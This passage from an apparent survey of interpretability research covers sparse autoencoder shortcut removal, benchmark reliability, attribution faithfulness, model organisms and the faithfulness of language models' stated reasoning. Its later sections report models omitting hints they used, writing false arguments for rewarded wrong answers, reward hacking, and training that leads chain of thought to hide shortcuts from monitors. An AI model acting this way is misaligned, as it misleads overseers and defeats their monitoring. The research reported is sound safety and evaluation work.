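SHIFT can remove a cue only if the autoencoder has features for it. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that whatever the features leave in the error term ε remains uninterpretable, and it may still affect the classifier. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trains specialised autoencoders to capture rare concepts and applies them to the same biography task. Its diagrams of the classifier still include error terms that matter to the output.

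An autoencoder's feature for a concept can also miss some examples of that concept. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem, called feature absorption. Because training rewards the use of few features, a feature for words that start with S may respond to 95% of such words and ignore the other 5%, which other features cover. A feature for female words might similarly ignore "sister" because a separate feature for siblings already responds to it. Switching off the feature for female words would then leave part of the gender cue in place, and retraining on biased data could make the classifier rely on it again. This does not seem to have happened in the biography experiment, where retraining lowered the match with gender from 54.0% to 52.0%.

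Feature labels can also be wrong, because they usually come from the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and those may not represent everything it responds to. A feature labelled "nursing" might also respond weakly to women in general, and a person relying on the label would keep it. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described a feature by topic, such as politics, when it tracked grammar, such as plural nouns. Switching features off and measuring the result gives some protection against bad labels, but telling whether a cue has gone requires data in which the cue and the correct answer differ. SHIFT can repair a classifier without such data, but the researchers needed them to show that the repair had worked.

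### A benchmark for removing spurious correlations

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test, Spurious Correlation Removal. The test trains a classifier on biased data, switches off a fixed number of the features most strongly associated with the spurious cue, and measures how much accuracy on the intended task improves. They applied this and seven other measures to more than 200 autoencoders. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn small and large sets of features together, did best at removing spurious correlations, although they were slightly worse at reconstructing activations.

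The test uses gender labels instead of a person to identify the gender features. It can therefore show whether an autoencoder separates gender from profession, but not whether anyone would notice the gender features.

It may not measure even that reliably. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the score in three ways:

- **Repeating the test.** With ten features switched off, one autoencoder had an average score of 0.174. Two autoencoders tested once each would have to differ by at least 0.031 for the difference to be reliable.
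- **Following the training.** An autoencoder should improve as it learns, but the score fell during training for two of the four autoencoders when the test switched off ten features. When it switched off 500, the score generally fell.
- **Using known features.** Artificial activations made it possible to compare the score with the true quality of 35 autoencoders. The correlation was 0.65 with ten features switched off, but −0.64 with 500.

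*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) built the artificial activations from 16,384 known features. When the test switched off ten features, a perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones, possibly because it has only one feature for the cue, so the other nine that the test switches off must represent something else.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the score. *Aligned Training* (2026), from the same month, still uses it as evidence that a new training method produces better features. Chanin's criticism applies less to SHIFT itself, because a person decides how many features to switch off and can stop when the remaining ones look relevant.

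### Autoencoders that are nearly random

More fundamentally, the features may not belong to the language model at all. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. The reconstructions captured 71% of the variation, but the autoencoders recovered mostly the common features. Three of the types recovered only 7% to 9% of all the true features, and the best recovered 43%.

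This is a problem for finding shortcuts. An autoencoder is likely to have features for pronouns because they are common in ordinary text, but a hospital's label or an unusual phrase in a form may be too rare to have its own feature.

The researchers then compared normal autoencoders for real language models with versions that they had kept close to random. In the most successful version, each feature's direction had to stay near its random starting point. The table compares it with a fully trained autoencoder, where higher scores are better:

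| Test | Nearly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Can a language model describe the features? | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Does one feature identify a given concept? | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Can changing features alter one fact and leave others alone? | 0.73 | 0.72 |

With tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance, so a feature that is easy to describe is not good evidence that the autoencoder has found how the model represents a concept.

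"Nearly random" needs some qualification, because each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees during training, which leaves considerable room for learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score for altering facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

They also did not test the removal of spurious correlations. SHIFT improved the biography classifier whether or not its features match the model's own units, and that result does not depend on an interpretability score. But Marks and colleagues compared their features only with neurons. Repeating SHIFT with a nearly random autoencoder would show how much of its success depends on what the autoencoder learned.

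### Importance without direction

SHIFT also depends on ranking the features correctly. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared SHAP's rankings with the results of changing the features directly. They used an autoencoder with 32,768 features on GPT-2 and trained two classifiers on those features to recognise positive and negative film reviews. They increased the strength of 116 features, one at a time, and measured how much GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

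The rank correlation between a feature's SHAP importance and the size of the change was 0.26 for one classifier and 0.28 for the other, which is modest but unlikely to be due to chance. For the direction of the change, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically significant. SHAP gave some indication of which features mattered, but not of whether they made "wonderful" more or less likely.

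Integrated gradients did no better on direction. For the more complex classifier, the attribution methods agreed with each other much more closely (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is weak evidence that their attributions are correct.

The design may account for part of the mismatch, because SHAP explained the review classifiers while the interventions measured GPT-2's choice of words, and a feature can affect the two differently. SHIFT estimates effects on the same classifier that it edits. It also ranks features by the size of their effect, and a person then judges which are relevant, so the importance of a feature matters more than the direction of its effect.

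More worryingly, the study found that SHAP scores were much worse at identifying which features had changed when evidence was removed than when it was added. The AUC was 0.79 when the researchers added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, but 0.52, close to guessing, when they deleted the only emotional word from a sentence. Missing watermarks on bird photographs were similarly hard to detect.

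### Models trained to have a fault

Researchers arranged the data so that the biography classifier would learn a shortcut. Interpretability methods are often tested on models like this, which are called model organisms when they are trained on purpose to show a particular unwanted behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the results of these tests depend on how researchers introduce the behaviour.

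They trained each of 61 small language models to show one of three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. They also trained another 96 models to imitate the outputs of other models.

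The behaviour was still much easier for interpretability methods to find in some models than in others. One method, which uses a second language model to describe activations in words, identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time in those that had learned by imitation. The behaviour also tended to be harder to find when it was built into a model's normal training, which is closer to how real faults arise. The order of the training data made little difference, so these gaps are unlikely to be random variation between runs.

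Szablewski and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their main results because they gave so little usable signal. But they cite an earlier blind exercise in which teams used autoencoders, among other tools, to identify a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. Both results concern general behaviour, not classifiers with a spurious cue, and the models Szablewski and colleagues studied have only about a billion parameters.

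The biography classifier is more natural than these models in that its gender features came from the language model's ordinary training, since Marks and colleagues trained only the final linear layer. If a developer retrained the whole network on biased data, the shortcut might depend on new internal features that an autoencoder trained on the original network might not include.

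## Reasons a language model gives for its own answer

The biography classifier produced only a label, so researchers had to search its internal features for the gender cue. A large language model can also explain its answers in words. Such an explanation mentions only some of the facts in the question. If it omits a fact the model relied on, it is unfaithful, even if every reason it gives is sensible.

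In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. One was a 54-year-old man who was highly intelligent and compassionate. The other was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else unchanged. This time the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. If gender had not mattered, it would still have preferred the 26-year-old.

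In the original trials, 85% of the explanations cited traits or skills, 62% cited age and none cited gender. After the swap, 83% cited traits or skills, 72% cited age and again none cited gender. The reasons changed to suit the choice. One explanation cited the younger woman's problem-solving skills as the reason for choosing her, another cited the older woman's experience, and either would convince a reader who saw it alone.

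### Testing one concept at a time

The swap tests a suspicion that someone already has. Matton and colleagues turned it into a general method in which nobody has to name the cue beforehand. A helper language model, GPT-4o, does much of the work:

1. The helper lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and other values that each could take.
2. It rewrites the question several times, each time changing or removing one concept and keeping the rest.
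3. The model under test answers the original and every edited question 50 times, with an explanation each time.
4. The researchers estimate each concept's causal effect from how much the edits change the answers.
5. The helper reads the explanations and judges which concepts they present as having influenced the answer.
6. The researchers calculate the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them.

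If P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and P′(y) is its probability after an edit, the effect of the edit is

effect = Σ P′(y) ln(P′(y) / P(y))

where the sum runs over the possible answers. A concept's causal effect is the average over its edits. For the nurses, swapping the genders gives 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42, where zero would mean that the swap made no difference. The correlation in the last step is the faithfulness score. It is high if the explanations mostly cite the concepts that matter most, and negative if they mostly cite those that matter least.

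Each question has only a few concepts, so a correlation computed from one question alone is unreliable. The researchers therefore use a statistical model that pools information across questions. They assume, for example, that concepts related to social identity have effects of similar size throughout a dataset.

One test question describes a rich man and a low-income man who are helping with a library bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model has to say who is generally incompetent, or that the answer is undetermined. The table shows each concept's effect and how often the explanations cited it:

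| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 | 55% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% | 0.03 | 10% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | | 0.45 | |

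GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined", and its explanations cited the ambiguity of the question. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man asking for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid potentially harmful judgments about social groups. Earlier work on these questions had not reported this pattern, so the method can reveal influences that researchers were not looking for. However, it detects only the influence of concepts that the helper finds in the text, so it would miss a model's preference for the first answer on the list.

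The scores need careful interpretation. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 even though its explanations hardly ever mentioned wealth, which substantially affected its answers. For Claude, all three effects round to 0.03, so there was little influence to explain. Its score of 0.45 depends on tiny differences and on the results for other questions.

The table below shows the overall scores on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams, with 90% intervals:

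| Model | Social bias | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence. GPT-3.5 had the highest scores, but it may do more harm than GPT-4o because its unfaithful explanations more often hid social bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid the influence of safety training.

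One medical question was about a young woman who had collapsed during cheerleading practice and was refusing hospital meals. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. In almost all of them, Claude cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.10 or less.

The method relies on a helper language model, which may also be unreliable, to choose the concepts, edit the questions and interpret the explanations. Matton and colleagues found that the helper, GPT-4o, generally did this well but sometimes made mistakes, and it was also one of the models under test. UNMASK also relies on a language model's edits, but it uses a program to confirm that each pattern has been removed. Changing one concept at a time can also fail to show an effect when concepts are correlated, just as removing either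 "superb" or "moving" from the film review had little effect.

*Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) applied the same measure to GPT-4.1-mini and two Llama models, with 20 questions from each dataset. On the medical questions, the smallest model had the highest score, 0.29, but answered only 44% correctly, while GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.17 and answered 92% correctly. Asking for the explanation after the answer lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score on the bias questions from 0.51 to 0.42 but raised the smaller Llama's score on the medical questions from 0.14 to 0.42. Most of the uncertainty intervals extend about 0.3 in either direction, so few of these differences are reliable.

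Training Llama to follow instructions also seemed to help, raising the smaller model's medical score from 0.02 to 0.29. McMillan and colleagues warn that the gain may partly reflect tidier answers, which the helper can judge more easily. They also consider the measure inconsistent because it depends on language models.

### Hint tests

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by adding a hint themselves. In a hint test, they ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could follow such hints while giving other reasons in their explanations.

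Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) extended the test to reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. When the models used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for these answers without mentioning the hints.

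Leaving out a hint is different from inventing a reason, however. Exame describes a 2026 paper by Zaman and Srivastava, who found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint passed other measures of faithfulness. For example, if a hint leads a model to look for arguments in favour of answer C, those arguments may well contribute to its choice. The written reasoning would then be partly faithful, but it still wouldn't tell a reader about the hint.

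Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, tested explanations that models gave after answering. They used four kinds of hint:

- **Unauthorised access:** a statement that someone had obtained the answer without permission.
- **Metadata:** the answer in markup around the question.
- **Opinion:** a sentence such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is C."
- **Grading code:** a line of code that gives away the answer.

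The researchers kept only cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, then asked the model for its reasons. A second language model judged whether the explanation mentioned the hint and relied on it. These judgments agreed with human judgments about 93% of the time.

GPT-4o's explanations acknowledged the professor's opinion in 54% of cases, unauthorised access in 26%, the grading code in 14% and the metadata in none. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures in the same order were 68%, 54%, 4% and zero. Each percentage is based on only 50 cases, and both models are old, but the differences between hints are large. A model that readily acknowledges one kind of hint may omit another, so a good result on professors' opinions is little evidence that the model would acknowledge metadata.

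The source of the hint also mattered. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, followed a Stanford professor's opinion more often than a taxi driver's. Alon and colleagues needed 1,327 questions to collect 1,000 answers changed by the professor's opinion, and 2,627 to collect as many changed by the taxi driver's. The explanations for those changed answers credited the professor 21.2% of the time and the taxi driver 2.3%.

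This test includes only cases where a hint changed the answer, so it cannot measure how often an explanation wrongly attributes the answer to a hint that had no effect. The equivalent error in a heatmap is highlighting a hospital tag that the network does not use.

### Words the model names and words that matter

A more direct way to compare stated reasons with heatmaps is to use each to select words. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, asked models to name the words that mattered most to their answers. They also selected words using attention weights, gradients and gradient times input. They then masked the selected words and measured how often the model's answer changed.

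At first, the test often failed because the models were poor at the tasks. On one task, where the model had to say whether one sentence followed from another, Mistral-7B gave the same answer even when the researchers masked every word. No selection of words can do well when the model ignores the text. The researchers therefore trained the models on each task and repeated the test. The table shows how often the answer changed, as a percentage, for the sentence-pair task after training:

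| Model | Words the model named | Best attribution method | Random words | Words people had marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 16.3 | 50.0 | 27.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 33.0 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.3 | 46.0 | 28.3 | 51.0 |

For two of the three models, masking random words changed more answers than masking the words the model had named. The best attribution method also beat the named words on the other two tasks, but by a smaller margin.

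The comparison is somewhat biased against the words the models named. The models sometimes listed too few words, or words that were not in the text, which left fewer to mask. The extra training changed how the models classified text without teaching them to report what they used. Before that training, Llama-3-8B was already good at identifying medical professions from biographies. On that task, masking the words it named changed 36.9% of its answers, compared with 28.8% for the best attribution method. Masked text may also be unfamiliar to these models, as in other erasure tests. The results are good evidence that a model's own list can be a poor guide to what it used, but they do not show that attribution is always better.

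### Using attribution to guide the explanation

If attribution finds evidence that a model's explanation leaves out, it might help the model write a better one. This is the idea behind Faithfulness Serum, the method that Alon and colleagues propose:

1. Use a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse heatmaps, to score how much each token of the question contributed to the answer.
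2. Ask the model to explain its answer.
3. While it writes, add extra attention to the tokens with high scores.

If A_i is the attention on token i and R_i is its relevance, between 0 and 1, the new attention is

A_i′ = A_i + αR_i

The researchers make this change in three layers, around the point where the model's answer begins to stabilize. They set α as high as they can without making the text repetitive, which is 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B. That value would raise the attention on a token with a relevance of 1 from 0.01 to 0.07.

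The table shows the percentage of cases in which Llama's explanation acknowledged the hint, out of 1,000 for each type. The open question was "What were the reasons behind your choice?", and the direct question was an instruction to list any hint from outside the question.

| Hint | Open question | Open question with Serum | Direct question | Direct question with Serum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 8.6 | 15.9 | 48.3 | 62.3 |
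| Metadata | 3.0 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Opinion | 36.1 | 47.7 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| Grading code | 2.8 | 10.7 | 24.5 | 25.8 |

Serum helped with every hint, but after an open question the explanations still omitted each hint except the professor's opinion at least 84% of the time. Asking directly about the hint helped more than Serum did for three of the four hints. But users have no reason to ask about a hint unless they already suspect it, whereas Serum does not require them to suspect anything. Testing a "hospital tag" as a concept also depended on the user suspecting the tag first.

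Adjusting α for each explanation worked better. In a smaller test, it raised the rate for grading code from 10.7% to 34.0%, but required writing each explanation about seven times. The gains were smaller when the researchers replaced the relevance scores with a simpler measure based on attention, so the quality of the attribution seems to matter. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders cannot use it on a model they can reach only through an online service.

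Serum makes an explanation more likely to mention evidence that the attribution method has found. If the method misses a cue, as integrated gradients and others did in the tests with planted shortcuts, Serum doesn't make the explanation more likely to mention it.

### When training reaches the written reasoning

Developers also read a model's written reasoning to check for another kind of shortcut, called reward hacking, in which the model games a task, for example by exploiting a flaw in how a program grades the answers. The hospital tag and the gender cue, by contrast, are correlations in the data. In both cases the model can score well without doing the intended task, and a reader may hope to learn how from its reasoning.

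A model's written reasoning may become less revealing if training penalises its content. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90 of them. After training that penalises every mention, it takes 80 and mentions 30. The number of shortcuts it mentions has fallen by two thirds, but the total has fallen by only a fifth. Anyone who judged the training by the written reasoning would overestimate how much it had helped.

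A model penalized for written reasoning that reveals a shortcut can avoid the penalty either by doing the task properly or by leaving the shortcut out of the text, and the second may be easier to learn. Google avoids training on the results of monitoring written reasoning so that the reasoning stays useful for monitoring, according to the safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

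Applying a penalty only to a model's final answer may not protect its reasoning, according to the research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*. The model writes its answer after its reasoning, so harmless-looking reasoning makes a harmless-looking answer more likely. Training that rewards the answer also strengthens the reasoning that led to it.

Training can also make a model's explanations more honest. Siegel and Turpin, in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe a way to train models to admit when a cue in the prompt has influenced them. In their experiments, a cue such as a professor's stated opinion indicated which wrong answer would earn a reward. All the models learned to exploit these cues, but those trained to admit it almost always did so, even for kinds of cue that this training had not covered. The model still takes the shortcut, but its developers can find out and fix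 the problem. As with hint tests, the researchers knew what an honest explanation should mention. It is harder to train a model to report cues that its developers do not know about.

### Turning activations into text

Another approach is to translate a model's internal state into words instead of asking the model for its reasons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders for this purpose in 2026. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation as a list of features that someone has to label, while a natural language autoencoder describes it in English. It has two parts, both adapted from the model under study:

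- **The verbalizer** turns an activation, h, into four or five short pieces of text.
- **The reconstructor** reads only that text and produces an estimate of the activation, ĥ.

Training rewards the verbalizer when ĥ is close to h. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E is the average over many activations and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the text was no more useful than always guessing the average. For three Claude models, the scores were between about 0.6 and 0.8.

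*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a description can allow a good reconstruction of an activation without being faithful. Suppose an activation is described as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as representing the model's decision to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation and may be enough to reconstruct it. The second part explains what the activation does. Replacing that explanation with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would affect the score only as far as the new wording changed the reconstruction, so a false explanation could score as well as a true one.

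The reconstructor could also learn to read text that is meaningless to people, much as a predictor can learn to read a full stop as "positive". To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer on ordinary summaries, then penalised it for moving too far from that style. They found little evidence of hidden codes when they paraphrased the descriptions, though readable text can still be wrong.

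They also tested how the score responds to individual claims. Removing a true claim about the input text increased the reconstruction error more than removing a false one, which gives the method some support. But removing a false claim related to the text also increased the error more than removing an unrelated one, as expected if the score rewards closeness to the right activation rather than truth itself. The rate of invented details also stayed level during training. None of the claims in this test concerned what the model was doing with the information, which is what an explanation most needs to get right.

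Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already acknowledged much of this. They advise people to look for recurring themes and to check them by other means. In one case, a description indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. In another case, descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, which led them to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated but the responses had not.

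*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* overstates the problem when it replies that such checks are unavailable where people most need them, such as when a model may have a hidden goal. An automated auditor using the method identified the cause of a hidden behaviour without access to the training data, although researchers had planted that behaviour and so knew the answer. For a model in ordinary use, there is no known answer to compare with, but researchers can still change the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes as the description predicts.

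The paper proposes this kind of check. A researcher would edit only the part of the description that explains what the activation does. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score is not evidence for that part. If it changes, the researcher can use the difference to steer the model, as with "rabbit" and "mouse", and check whether the model then behaves as the explanation predicts. Even a successful result would leave some doubt, because several explanations may predict the same change in behaviour. For example, an activation that seems to represent a belief might only represent an instruction in the prompt.
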